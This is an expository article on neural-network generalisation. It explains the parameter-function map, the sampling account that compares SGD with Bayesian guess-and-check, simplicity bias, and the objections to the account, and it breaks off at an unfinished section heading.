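# Why neural networks generalise, and the account of stochastic gradient descent as a sampler of functions

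## What is puzzling about generalisation, and what does the sampling account say?

Generalisation is a trained model's ability to give correct answers on data it was not trained on. Neural networks do this better than older statistical learning theory gives reason to expect. They are usually overparameterised, meaning they have more adjustable numbers than they need to fit their training examples exactly. Many settings of those numbers fit the examples but would fail on new data, yet training seldom ends at one of them. One explanation, the sampling account, holds that randomly chosen settings mostly compute simple functions, and that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, arrives at a given function about as often as random sampling from the settings that fit the examples would.

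### Learning from labelled examples

Supervised learning starts from examples labelled with the right answer. CIFAR-10, a widely used collection, consists of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, each labelled with one of ten classes, such as aeroplane, cat or frog. A classifier is a function that assigns a label to every possible input, including pictures nobody has taken yet. A learning algorithm takes a finite list of labelled examples, the training set S, and returns a classifier.

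Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, set out the two standard measures of success. The training error of a classifier h is the fraction of S that it gets wrong. Its true risk is the chance that it gets a fresh example wrong,

L(h) = P( h(X) ≠ Y ),

where the input X and its label Y come from the same unknown distribution that produced the training examples. Since nobody knows that distribution, nobody can calculate the true risk. Practitioners therefore keep some labelled examples out of training and report the error on those, the test error.

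A neural network is a classifier that passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a simple nonlinear operation to them, commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The multipliers in these sums, together with the constants that most networks add to them, are the network's weights, written collectively as θ. The value of θ determines which function the network computes.

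Training adjusts θ to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the correct labels and that, unlike a plain count of mistakes, changes smoothly as the weights change. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, give the basic learning rule as

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t)).

Here L is the loss, t counts the steps, ∇L is the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest, and the learning rate η sets the size of each step downhill. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates that direction from a small random batch of training examples at each step, because using the whole training set would take too much computation. The starting weights are random, typically drawn independently from a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero.

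### Real labels and random labels

Classical learning theory uses capacity, a measure of how flexibly a class of classifiers can fit arbitrary data, to explain when a low training error implies a low test error. For classifiers with two labels, the usual measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can separate three suitably placed points in all eight ways but cannot do so for any four points, so their VC dimension is three. If the VC dimension is finite and the training set is large relative to it, then with high probability every classifier in the class has a training error close to its true risk, however the algorithm picked its classifier. A network's class contains every function it can compute with some setting of its weights, and capacity grows with the number of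 weights.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this way of thinking with a simple experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced the label of each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with a random one, then trained standard networks with the same settings as before. One picture of a dog might now be labelled "ship" and the next "frog", so there was no pattern linking images to labels for the networks to learn. The networks still fitted the random labels. The figures below come from runs without any of the usual methods for discouraging complicated solutions.

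| Network | Weights | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | real | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | real | 100% | 76.07% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | random | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | real | 100% | 52.39% |
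| Fully connected, three layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | random | 100% | 10.48% |

The test accuracies on random labels are close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, but the perfect training accuracy is puzzling. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on the real ones, and the networks also fitted images whose pixels Zhang and colleagues had scrambled or replaced with noise. On the much larger ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels without retuning. When the researchers randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted all the training data, and test error rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels.

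Capacity is a property of the class of functions and doesn't depend on the labels. A bound on the generalisation gap based only on capacity must therefore hold for both runs of the Inception network, including the one with perfect training accuracy and an error of about 90% on new images. This makes the bound too loose to be useful for the run that went well. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about Rademacher complexity, a measure related to the VC dimension, which captures how well the best function in a class can match random labels on the given inputs. For these networks it should be close to its maximum. They also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n points in d dimensions. For a data set like CIFAR-10, that is little more than 100,000 weights, and the networks in the table have over ten times as many.

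SGD found weights that fit the random labels, so we can't explain generalisation by saying that SGD reaches only a small, well-behaved part of what the network could express and that the effective capacity is therefore low. Explicit regularisers, which penalise or hinder complicated solutions, don't account for the success either. Random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights together raised the Inception network's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%. This is a worthwhile gain, but it is small compared with the gap between 85.75% and the 10% expected from guessing.

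None of this contradicts the classical theorems, because they do not apply here. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that a learner needs low capacity to have a guarantee that holds for every possible data distribution, but a learner without that guarantee may still do well on the distributions it encounters. The explanation therefore has to come from elsewhere, possibly from the architecture. In the table, the fully connected network has slightly more weights than the Inception network and also fits the real labels perfectly, but its test accuracy is 33 points lower, so how the weights are connected evidently matters much more than how many there are.

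### Why fitting the data is not enough

A network that generalises must favour some of the functions that fit its training data over others. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images and ten classes, so there are 10^10,000 ways to label the test images, and each is compatible with a perfect fit on the training set. An algorithm that chose uniformly at random among them would score 10% on average, however many training images it had seen, because the training labels would place no constraint on the test labels.

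So every successful learner has an inductive bias, meaning that it favours some functions over others in ways the data alone do not dictate. (This is unrelated to the "bias terms" in a network, which are constants added to its weighted sums.) The no-free-lunch theorems show that every learning algorithm does badly on some distribution of data, so a bias can only be good for some kinds of problem. A bias can be a restriction, as when a statistician considers only straight lines, or a preference among functions that all remain possible. The random-label experiment all but rules out a restriction in large networks, which leaves a preference that nobody deliberately built in.

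Many theorists have looked for this preference in the training algorithm, under the name of implicit bias. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, note that networks generalise under many different optimisers and loss functions, and doubt that the special properties of any one of them fully explain generalisation. They therefore studied a crude rule that draws the weights uniformly, within fixed limits, from all the settings that fit the data. Nobody could run this rule on a large network, but they proved that it generalises when some smaller network explains the data. If the smaller network has width w and depth d, and the full one has width W and depth D, the probability of an error on a new input is at most of the order of wdWD/n for n training examples, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dimensions of the input and output. Under these conditions, generalisation does not require a clever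 optimiser, though the theorem leaves open whether real optimisers contribute to it.

### From weights to functions

To compare blind drawing with SGD one needs a way of passing from weights, which both procedures handle, to functions, which are what generalise or fail to. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, introduced the parameter-function map for the purpose. It is the rule M that takes each setting of the weights to the function the network then computes:

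M : θ ↦ f_θ.

Many parameter settings give the same function. In a ReLU network, for example, doubling a hidden unit's bias and all the weights into it, then halving all the weights out of it, leaves the output unchanged. Functions need not have equal shares of the settings, and the whole account depends on how unequal the shares are.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, define three distributions over functions on this basis. Let p(θ) be the distribution from which the random weights come, and let 1{…} equal 1 when the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise. The prior over functions is then

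P(f) = ∫ 1{M(θ) = f} p(θ) dθ.

This is the probability that an untrained network with random weights computes f. It is also the volume of the region of weight space that M maps to f, with each part of the region weighted by how likely the random draw is to land there.

Next comes the effect of data. Suppose that one draws weights at random, checks them against the training set, throws them away if they get even one example wrong, and repeats until a setting fits everything. This procedure is guess-and-check, and the function it ends with follows the posterior distribution

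P_B(f|S) = P(S|f) P(f) / P(S).

The term P(S|f) is 1 if f agrees with every example in S and 0 if it does not. P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that agree with S, or equivalently the chance that a single guess succeeds. The B stands for Bayes, since the formula is Bayes' rule with a likelihood that can only be 0 or 1. For two functions f and g that both fit the data, the rule gives

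P_B(f|S) / P_B(g|S) = P(f) / P(g).

The data only eliminate functions, so the remaining functions have the same relative probabilities in the posterior as they had in the prior.

People train networks with SGD, however, and not by guessing. The SGD distribution is the probability that training from random starting weights ends at f:

P_SGD(f|S) = ∫∫ 1{M(θ′) = f} p_SGD(θ′ | θ₀, S) p(θ₀) dθ₀ dθ′.

The inner term p_SGD(θ′ | θ₀, S) is the probability that SGD, starting at θ₀ and training on S, stops at θ′. One can think of P_SGD(f|S) as the size of f's basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training leads to f. Mingard and colleagues stop each run after the first pass through the data in which the network classifies all of S correctly. They count two networks as computing the same function if both give the same labels to a fixed set of test inputs, since two trained networks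 will almost never agree on every conceivable image. Each function is then represented by a string of zeros and ones.

The definitions of P_B and P_SGD allow them to differ, because a region of weight space might have a large volume but a small basin of attraction, or the reverse. If the two distributions differ greatly, SGD contributes an important bias of its own, but if they are broadly similar across many networks and data sets, the preference comes mainly from the map.

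### Three claims in one account

The account is a conjunction, and its parts can fail separately:

- Random weights favour simple functions: P(f) is much larger for functions with short descriptions than for complex ones.
- SGD finds functions roughly as often as guess-and-check would: P_SGD(f|S) is close to P_B(f|S).
- The functions worth learning are themselves simple.

The claim about random weights concerns the network alone, without data or training. The natural measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. No procedure can compute it in general, so experimenters use substitutes such as the length of a compressed file. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that P(f), the probability that random weights produce the function f, should fall exponentially as complexity rises. In small networks with random weights, they found that these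 probabilities vary over many orders of magnitude. The volume hypothesis is that the weight settings that generalise well fill most of the space of settings that fit the data. It often appears in the literature as a rival starting point, but *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) instead treats it as a consequence of simplicity bias. If the target function is simple, it and similar functions already have a large share of the prior probability, which they keep when the data rule out other functions.

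Valle Pérez and colleagues informally assumed that SGD samples the weights with zero training error close to uniformly. This assumption concerns where training ends, not how it gets there. Hardly any simple function fits random labels, so P(S), the probability that randomly drawn weights fit the training set, is tiny, and guess-and-check would take impractically long. SGD needed only a little more time on random labels than on real ones, so it is a far better search method than guessing. The assumption is only that, among the functions that fit, SGD ends at each one about as often as guessing would.

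The sampling account assumes that the functions worth learning are simple. This is a claim about the world, or at least about the data sets people collect, and no study of networks could establish it. Valle Pérez and colleagues think there are many reasons to believe it, and their own small network generalised badly, as expected, when they gave it a complex target. Sterkenburg and colleagues regard the assumption as the weak point of every explanation of this kind. They know of no theorem that ties the simplicity of a single function to generalisation, as classical theorems do for the capacity of a class, and how simple a function looks depends on the language used to describe it. On their view, the word "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption about the problem sound like a methodological principle. They seem right about what the account assumes, but it is less clear that this counts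 as an objection, because the no-free-lunch theorems imply that any explanation of success must assume something about the data. The dependence on language also has a partial answer here, since the quantity that enters the posterior is P(f), which the network and its starting distribution fix without anyone choosing a language. The claim that then needs support is that real targets have a high P(f), for which "simple" is shorthand.

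Together, the claims cover both halves of the random-label experiment. With real labels, some function of high prior probability fits the training set, and training probably ends at or near it. With random labels, only complex functions fit, so training ends at one of those, which does not help classify new images. The network and the algorithm are the same in both cases, so the difference in outcome comes from the labels. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues similarly describe generalisation as the joint product of architecture, training algorithm and structure in the data.

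### A unit small enough to calculate by hand

A threshold unit, or perceptron, is about the simplest neural network. Suppose one has three inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃, each 0 or 1, three weights and no bias term. It outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ is greater than zero and 0 otherwise. The weights are independent draws from a continuous distribution that is symmetric about zero. We write each input as a string, so 110 means x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0. The input 000 always gives 0 because its sum is zero. That leaves seven inputs and 2⁷ = 128 conceivable ways to label them.

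The labelling that gives 1 to all seven inputs has prior probability 1/8. The inputs 100, 010 and 001 each isolate one weight, so all three weights must be positive, and then every other sum is positive too. Each weight is positive with probability 1/2, which gives 1/8 for all three. If all 128 labellings were equally likely, this one would have probability 1/128, so the map from weights to functions makes it sixteen times as likely. Part of the increase arises because the unit can produce only 32 of the 128 labellings, but even if those 32 were equally likely, the all-ones labelling would have probability only 1/32.

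Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, proved a general result of which this is one case. For a unit with n inputs and no bias term, the number t of inputs that it labels 1 is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1, so that

P(t) = 2⁻ⁿ.

With n = 3 and t = 7 this is 1/8 again. The proof fixes the sizes of the weights and varies only their signs. If the sizes are 4, 2 and 1, the largest weight in a sum always decides its sign. The weight of size 4 is the largest in four of the seven sums, the weight of size 2 in two, and the weight of size 1 in one. Making a weight positive therefore adds 4, 2 or 1 to t, and the eight combinations of signs give each number from 0 to 7 exactly once. Mingard and colleagues show that the eight counts always differ, whatever the sizes. Only one labelling has t = 7,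 so it gets the whole 1/8, whereas the 1/8 for a middling value of t is divided among several labellings.

With two training examples, 100 and 010, both labelled 1, the weights fit the data if and only if w₁ and w₂ are positive, which happens with probability P(S) = 1/4. The posterior probability of the all-ones labelling is therefore (1/8)/(1/4) = 1/2. If all 128 labellings had been equally likely before training, it would have been 1/32, because 32 of them fit the two examples. The input 110, which is not in the training set, is certain to get the label 1, because the sum of two positive weights is positive. If all labellings had been equally likely before training, it would get that label with probability only 1/2.

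The unit also shows how SGD can differ from guess-and-check. Suppose each weight starts at a random value drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and we train the unit with the perceptron rule, a simple form of SGD. The rule raises w₁ a little whenever the unit mislabels the input 100, does the same to w₂ for 010, and stops when the unit labels both correctly. If the steps are very small, a weight that started negative ends just above zero. The table lists the six labellings that fit the training examples, with the probability of each under guess-and-check and SGD.

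| Third weight | 001 | 101 | 011 | 111 | Guess-and-check | Small-step SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| negative, smaller in size than w₁ and w₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/6 | 1/24 |
| negative, in size between w₂ and a larger w₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| negative, in size between w₁ and a larger w₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| negative, larger in size than either, smaller than their sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/12 | 1/48 |
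| negative, larger in size than their sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/12 | 13/48 |

Both procedures give the all-ones labelling a probability of 1/2. The third input is off in both training examples, so training never changes w₃, which stays positive half the time. But training leaves w₁ or w₂ barely positive in many runs, so a negative w₃ easily outweighs it, and the labelling in the last row appears more than three times as often as under guess-and-check. In this toy case, the sampling claim is exactly right about the most probable function and quite wrong about some of the others. Measurements are needed to show whether such agreement or disagreement is more typical of networks with millions of weights.

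The unit generalises badly when the target does not suit its bias. If the true rule is exclusive or, meaning "exactly one of the first two inputs is on", the training examples stay the same but the right answer for 110 becomes 0. The unit gets this wrong every time, because no setting of its weights can express the rule. A larger network has settings that produce each answer, and which one it gives depends on how much of weight space those settings occupy.

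### Why the account matters for predicting structure

The account has attracted people who want to predict what goes on inside trained agents, systems that choose actions based on what they observe. The direct approach would be to follow training step by step. Simon and colleagues point out that this is difficult because, although every weight and gradient can be inspected, the interactions among them are nonlinear and involve an enormous number of variables. If training is close to a random draw from the weights that do well on the training task, one can instead ask what share of those weight settings contain a particular structure, such as an internal model of the agent's surroundings or a procedure that searches through possible plans. A share near one would mean that training very probably produces the structure, whatever the details of the optimiser. Moving from claims about functions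 to claims about structure requires a further argument, because two settings of the weights can compute the same function by different internal means, and the three distributions defined above do not distinguish between such settings.

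## Why would randomly chosen weights favour simple functions?

The sampling account depends on the prior probability P(f) being much larger for simple functions than for complex ones. The three-input threshold unit was small enough to check by hand. For larger networks, there is a general argument from the mathematical theory of computation, as well as experiments. The argument establishes less than it first seems to, so most of the evidence has to come from the experiments.

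### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x of zeros and ones is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million, because there are fewer than 2^k programs shorter than k bits, so programs much shorter than a million bits can print only a tiny fraction of the possible records. A function on a finite set of inputs can be written as a string by listing its outputs in a fixed order of the inputs. A function from seven bits to one bit has 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs, so its string is 128 bits long.

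Switching to another programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant, because any program can be run in the new language by adding an interpreter for the old one. The constant does not depend on x, so it hardly matters for very long strings, but it can be larger than the differences in complexity between short ones.

The coding theorem links a string's complexity to its probability. Suppose that a universal computer, one that can run any program, receives coin tosses as its program. A given program of l bits comes up with probability 2^(−l), so the string x appears with probability at least 2^(−K(x)), where K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. Leonid Levin proved that the probability equals 2^(−K(x)) up to a constant factor, so it falls exponentially as the string's complexity increases.

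The theorem does not directly apply to a neural network, because a network is not a universal computer and its weights are not programs. In *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018) asked how much of the theorem holds for ordinary maps in science and engineering, such as the rule by which an RNA sequence folds into a shape. They found that the upper limit on probability holds in a weaker form, but the lower limit does not hold.

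### Why a large share of weight space means a short description

Applied to a network, their derivation runs as follows. Computers store weights to finite precision, so the number of settings is finite, though enormous. One can write a program that goes through all of them, works out which function each setting computes, and so obtains a complete list of functions with their probabilities. The program then assigns every function a codeword, short for probable functions and long for improbable ones. A standard construction needs about log₂(1/P(f)) + 1 bits for f. To make the program print f, one only has to append f's codeword. It would run for longer than the age of the universe, but Kolmogorov complexity counts length and not time. Hence

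K(f) ≤ log₂(1/P(f)) + K(M) + c,

where K(M) is the length of a description of the parameter-function map, including the range of the weights, and c is a constant. Rearranged, this becomes

P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + K(M) + c).

In the threshold unit, the labelling that gives 1 to all seven inputs has probability 1/8, so its codeword takes 4 bits, while writing out the labels takes 7. Redundant weights have the same effect in a large network. If the weights take up N bits, all settings are equally likely, and r of those bits make no difference to the function f, then at least 2^r of the 2^N settings compute f, and N − r bits are enough to identify it. A function that requires an exact value for every weight has no such saving.

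The bound is only useful if K(M) is small compared with the complexity of typical outputs. Otherwise the description of the map could account for any pattern in the probabilities. Dingle and colleagues add that the map must be nonlinear, have many outputs and many more inputs than outputs, and not mostly produce strings like the digits of π, which have short programs but look random to any practical test. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that neural networks meet these conditions. The length of the instruction "read in the weights, fill in this architecture, evaluate it on every input" grows only logarithmically with the number n of input bits, while a typical Boolean function, one whose inputs and output are all bits, takes 2ⁿ bits to write down.

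The working version of the bound replaces K(f) with a computable estimate K̃(f), usually from a compression algorithm:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b).

The constants a and b depend on the map and on how complexity is estimated, but not on f. The slope a sets how fast the ceiling on probability drops. If a = 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the ceiling. For RNA sequences of 55 letters, Dingle and colleagues found a = 0.32, so ten extra units of their complexity measure lower the ceiling about ninefold. The slope can be predicted without sampling any probabilities, by dividing log₂ of the number of possible outputs by the largest complexity among them. The ceiling for the most complex outputs is then roughly the average probability of an output. The offset b accounts for the unknown constants. It is zero by default, and a modest sample is usually enough to estimate it.

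Dingle and colleagues also built a map with no bias towards simple outputs. They filled a 32 by 32 matrix with random entries of +1 and −1, multiplied random binary inputs by it, and replaced each resulting number with 1 or 0 according to its sign. More than half of the inputs mapped to under 0.1% of the outputs, so the map was strongly biased, but the probable outputs were no simpler than the rest. Which outputs were probable depended on the details of the matrix. When they instead generated the matrix by repeatedly shifting a simple first row along one place, the map did favour simple outputs. A simplicity bias therefore requires a simple map as well as redundancy.

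### Random networks on seven bits

Valle Pérez and colleagues tested the prediction on a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each and one binary output. There are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, functions from seven binary inputs to one binary output, and the network can express almost all of them. The researchers drew up to 10¹⁰ random settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared. If all functions were equally likely, a sample of that size would almost certainly contain no repeats. To estimate each function's complexity, they used a Lempel–Ziv measure, which counts the distinct patterns needed to build up the function's 128-bit string of outputs and multiplies the count by log₂ 128 = 7.

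Some functions appeared again and again, and all of these had low complexity. The frequencies followed Zipf's law, by which the probability of a function is inversely proportional to its rank in the list from most to least common. With no free parameter to adjust, the formula

P(r) = 1 / (r ln 2¹²⁸)

fits the measured curve closely. It gives the most common function a probability of about 1 in 89 and the least common about 3 × 10⁻⁴¹, a range of 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolation, since a sample of 10¹⁰ cannot resolve probabilities much below 10⁻¹⁰. But the measured part is striking enough, and it barely changed when the weights came from a uniform distribution instead of a Gaussian one.

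The bound guarantees little here, because a program that enumerates weight settings and evaluates a network would take more than 128 bits in most languages, which makes K(M) at least as large as the complexity of any function in the experiment. Dingle and colleagues had already remarked that, for other maps, the formula works perhaps surprisingly well outside the range in which it can be proved. The Boolean result is better read as an independent finding, though one that the theory suggested.

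In 2019 Mingard and colleagues proved part of this effect using the entropy of a Boolean function, which depends only on the fraction of inputs that the function maps to 1. The entropy is 0 when all the outputs are the same and 1 when they split evenly. Their result that a threshold unit is equally likely to produce every possible number of ones already amounts to a preference for low entropy. They also showed that adding a bias term to the unit strengthens this preference, and that in infinitely wide networks the preference grows with the number of ReLU layers.

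Entropy is a weak measure of complexity, though, since the string 010101… has the highest possible entropy despite its obvious pattern. To test whether the share of ones was all that mattered, Valle Pérez and colleagues trained a slightly smaller network on targets that all had entropy 1. The error on new inputs still rose with the Lempel–Ziv complexity of the target, so the bias cannot be only towards lopsided functions.

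### Weakening the bias on purpose

A correlation between simplicity bias and good generalisation might come from some third property of networks. In 2025 Mingard and colleagues pointed to this as the weakness of the earlier work, their own included: nobody had been able to change the bias much and see what happened. They found a way to do it with tanh, an S-shaped activation function that levels off at −1 and 1. When the random weights are small, nearby inputs to a deep tanh network stay close together from layer to layer. When the weights are large enough, small differences grow until nearby inputs give unrelated outputs, and the network is in its chaotic regime. (In ReLU networks, making all the weights larger mostly just rescales the output, and the bias hardly changes.)

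The researchers used ten-layer networks on the same seven-bit functions and varied σ_w, which sets the spread of the weights, from 1 to 8. At σ_w = 1 the prior looked like that of a ReLU network. At σ_w = 8 the bias towards simple functions was weaker, but the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average one. They then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. The chaotic networks (σ_w = 8) did much worse on simple targets, and both kinds did badly on very complex ones.

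Even a factor of 10²⁵ can be too small to make a random draw likely to be simple, because the number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If P(f) falls as 2^(−K), the two exponentials cancel, and random weights are about as likely to give a function of low complexity as one of high complexity. The measured distribution at σ_w = 1 was nearly flat. If P(f) falls only as 2^(−0.8K), the total probability at complexity K grows as 2^(0.2K), and functions of complexity 100 are together about a million times as probable as those near zero. Any single simple function is still far more probable than any single complex one, but there are so many complex functions that a random draw almost always gives one. In a run with 100 training examples and 10,000 samples, Mingard and colleagues found no solutions above a complexity of about 70 with σ_w = 1, and none below about 70 with σ_w = 8.

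They also discarded every solution above a chosen complexity. As they raised this limit past the complexity of the target, the error grew steadily for a learner that picks uniformly among the functions that fit, but barely changed for the network with σ_w = 1. Access to complex functions does little harm to a learner that almost never picks them. This is the most direct answer so far to the worry that overparameterised networks have too much capacity.

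The same pattern appeared with images. Fully connected tanh networks made more errors on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10 as σ_w or depth increased, and randomly drawn weights gave more complex functions on MNIST inputs at the higher σ_w. However, σ_w also sets where training starts, so changing it may alter the course of training as well as the prior. But in the Boolean case, Mingard and colleagues could predict the complexity of the trained networks' functions fairly well from the prior and the data alone, in both regimes. This suggests that the prior is the cause, at least in this small system.

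The chaotic networks also show that neural networks do not inherently favour simplicity. *Neural Redshift* (2024) examined untrained networks and, as summarised in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, found that most of weight space corresponds to functions of a characteristic complexity. That complexity is often low, but it depends on design choices such as the activation function. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites a 2025 design whose specialised activation functions produce a bias towards complex functions. The strong simplicity bias is therefore a property of the popular designs, and one plausible reason is that practitioners kept the designs that generalised.

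### Short logical formulas

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose a complexity measure and checked that it worked. *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (Mingard, 2025), an Oxford doctoral thesis, derives one from the network itself. It introduces a discrete fully connected network, whose weights are restricted to a few values, and proves that such networks correspond one to one with logical formulas in disjunctive normal form, which join groups of ANDs with ORs, such as "(x₁ and not x₃) or x₂". The length of the shortest formula for a function corresponds to the smallest total size of the weights that the network needs to compute that function.

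In this model the prior falls exponentially with formula length, and only functions with short formulas are learnable. Weight decay, a common training technique that keeps shrinking the weights, strengthens the preference for short formulas and markedly improves generalisation. The model is a toy, but formula length gives it an exact measure of simplicity, so there is no need to estimate simplicity with a compression algorithm.

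The thesis also reports Zipf's law as a universal pattern in the priors of successful networks and proves that efficient learning requires it. A flatter prior guarantees some error on new data, as in the chaotic regime, while a steeper one underfits many targets. Zipf's law and the exponential bound with a = 1 describe the same relationship. About 2^K functions are simpler than a given function of complexity K. If simpler functions are more probable, that function ranks about 2^K in order of probability, and Zipf's law gives it a probability of one over its rank, or about 2^(−K).

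Different measures of simplicity can give very different results for the same function. The table compares four functions of seven bits. Parity outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1.

| Function | Entropy | Shortest formula | One-bit input changes that flip the output | Shortest program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0 | trivial | none | very short |
| Copy the first input | 1 | one variable | 1 in 7 | very short |
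| Parity | 1 | 64 groups of seven variables | all | short |
| Typical random function | about 1 | long, but shorter than parity's | about half | about 128 bits |

### The missing half of the theorem

Parity has a short program but the longest formula of any function of seven bits, and the thesis treats it as a special case that generalises badly. This is consistent with the simplicity-bias bound, which sets only an upper limit on P(f). A function with high probability must be simple, but a simple function may have any probability below the limit, including zero.

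The threshold unit satisfies the bound, although it can never compute exclusive or, one of the simplest functions. A network that could express only linear functions, or only constant ones, would also satisfy it. So would a map with no bias at all, and Mingard's thesis gives an example in the chaotic tanh network of infinite depth, whose prior is uniform. Valle Pérez and colleagues say that the argument shows what form a map's bias takes if it has one, but does not prove that the map is biased.

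The gap matters because we can expect a network to learn a simple target only if that target is probable, and it is not enough that probable functions are simple. On a universal computer, the coding theorem guarantees that simple outputs are probable, which is why neural networks invite comparison with Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that weights hypotheses by roughly 2^(−K) and can eventually pick up any computable pattern. But Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, sets out a short argument, going back to Hilary Putnam, that no computable method can do this. For any computable predictor, choosing at each step an outcome to which it gives a probability of at most one half produces a computable sequence that the predictor never learns. Sampling the weights of a network is a computable procedure, so its prior has to miss some simple patterns.

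An ordinary network's bias towards simple functions misses some that a short program can compute by repeating a step many times. The program needs only a few bits for the loop, whereas the network passes its input through a fixed number of layers and has no compact way to repeat a step. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studied networks that do have loops and proved that the smallest weights able to compute a function f grow in step with K(f)/log₂ K(f). This link to Kolmogorov complexity is much tighter than any known for ordinary networks, but it concerns only the single best setting of the weights. The sampling account needs the full distribution under a Gaussian prior, and Musat's preliminary investigation suggests that this distribution does not match 2^(−K) even in networks with loops.

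Defenders of the account never claimed that every simple function has a large volume, and they offer counterexamples of their own, such as the identity function. They reply that the exceptions are unusual, and that much of the work on new architectures consists of giving networks access to simple functions that older designs handled badly. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* gives some formal support for the first claim. It shows that outputs with probabilities far below the ceiling come from unusually simple inputs. Few inputs are simple, so these outputs have little total probability, and a random draw will usually give an output near the ceiling. The result concerns random draws, though, and the targets people care about are not drawn at random from a network.

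The flat distribution at σ_w = 1 is better evidence than the bound, which doesn't by itself imply that simple functions are probable. If each level of complexity has about the same total probability, and there are far fewer functions at the simple levels, then simple functions must be more probable on average than complex ones. There can still be exceptions, such as parity, and the result is for Lempel–Ziv complexity on one small system.

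### Simple or smooth?

Another objection is that random weights may favour smooth functions, whose outputs seldom change between neighbouring inputs, rather than functions with short programs. Turning a function into a string of outputs discards the distances between inputs, which matter a great deal for photographs or sounds. For example, a function on the numbers between 0 and 1 that outputs 1 if the tenth decimal digit is odd has a very short program, but its output flips about ten billion times across the interval. A function that switches once, at an arbitrary threshold given to forty digits, needs a longer program, yet a network produces functions of this sort far more readily. A preference for smooth functions would make networks good at filling in between training examples without making them good at finding short programs.

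The defence has three parts. First, estimating probabilities by sampling requires distinct functions that can be counted, so some conversion to discrete form is unavoidable. Second, several measures of complexity give similar results, so the ideal measure probably would too. Third, smooth functions are themselves compressible, so a preference for them is one form of preference for low Kolmogorov complexity. The second argument seems the weakest, because measures that agree about a set of strings may not agree with a measure that uses the distances the strings leave out.

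The experiments took more account of the distance between inputs than the objection suggests. Besides Lempel–Ziv complexity and formula size, Valle Pérez and colleagues used two measures that count how often a small change to an input changes the output, and both correlated with probability on the seven-bit functions. But for networks on images, they and Mingard and colleagues relied on the critical sample ratio, the fraction of inputs that have a differently labelled neighbour close by. This measures smoothness, so the evidence from images doesn't show a bias towards short programs in any wider sense. Distinguishing a bias towards smoothness from a bias towards short programs requires functions that have short programs but aren't smooth. Parity is the obvious example, and it counts against the Kolmogorov reading.

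The derivation of the bound also has a problem with images. The labels of 1,000 images in two classes form a string of 1,000 bits, while the images take up millions. Since the map from weights to labels includes the images, it is far more complex than its outputs, which violates the condition that its complexity, K(M), be small. One can repair the argument by measuring the complexity of the labels given the images, which is the length of the shortest program that produces the labels when it has access to the images. This is a sensible notion of simplicity for a classifier, because a rule such as "mostly blue pixels" is short for a program that can read the pixels, but compressing the labels alone would not reveal it.

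## How does a bias towards simple functions limit the error on unseen data?

The guarantees that link the prior to the error on new data rest on a counting argument from the 1980s. They use only the probability P(f) and no separate measure of complexity, so it matters less for generalisation than one might expect whether random weights favour short programs, short formulas or smooth functions.

### A list fixed in advance

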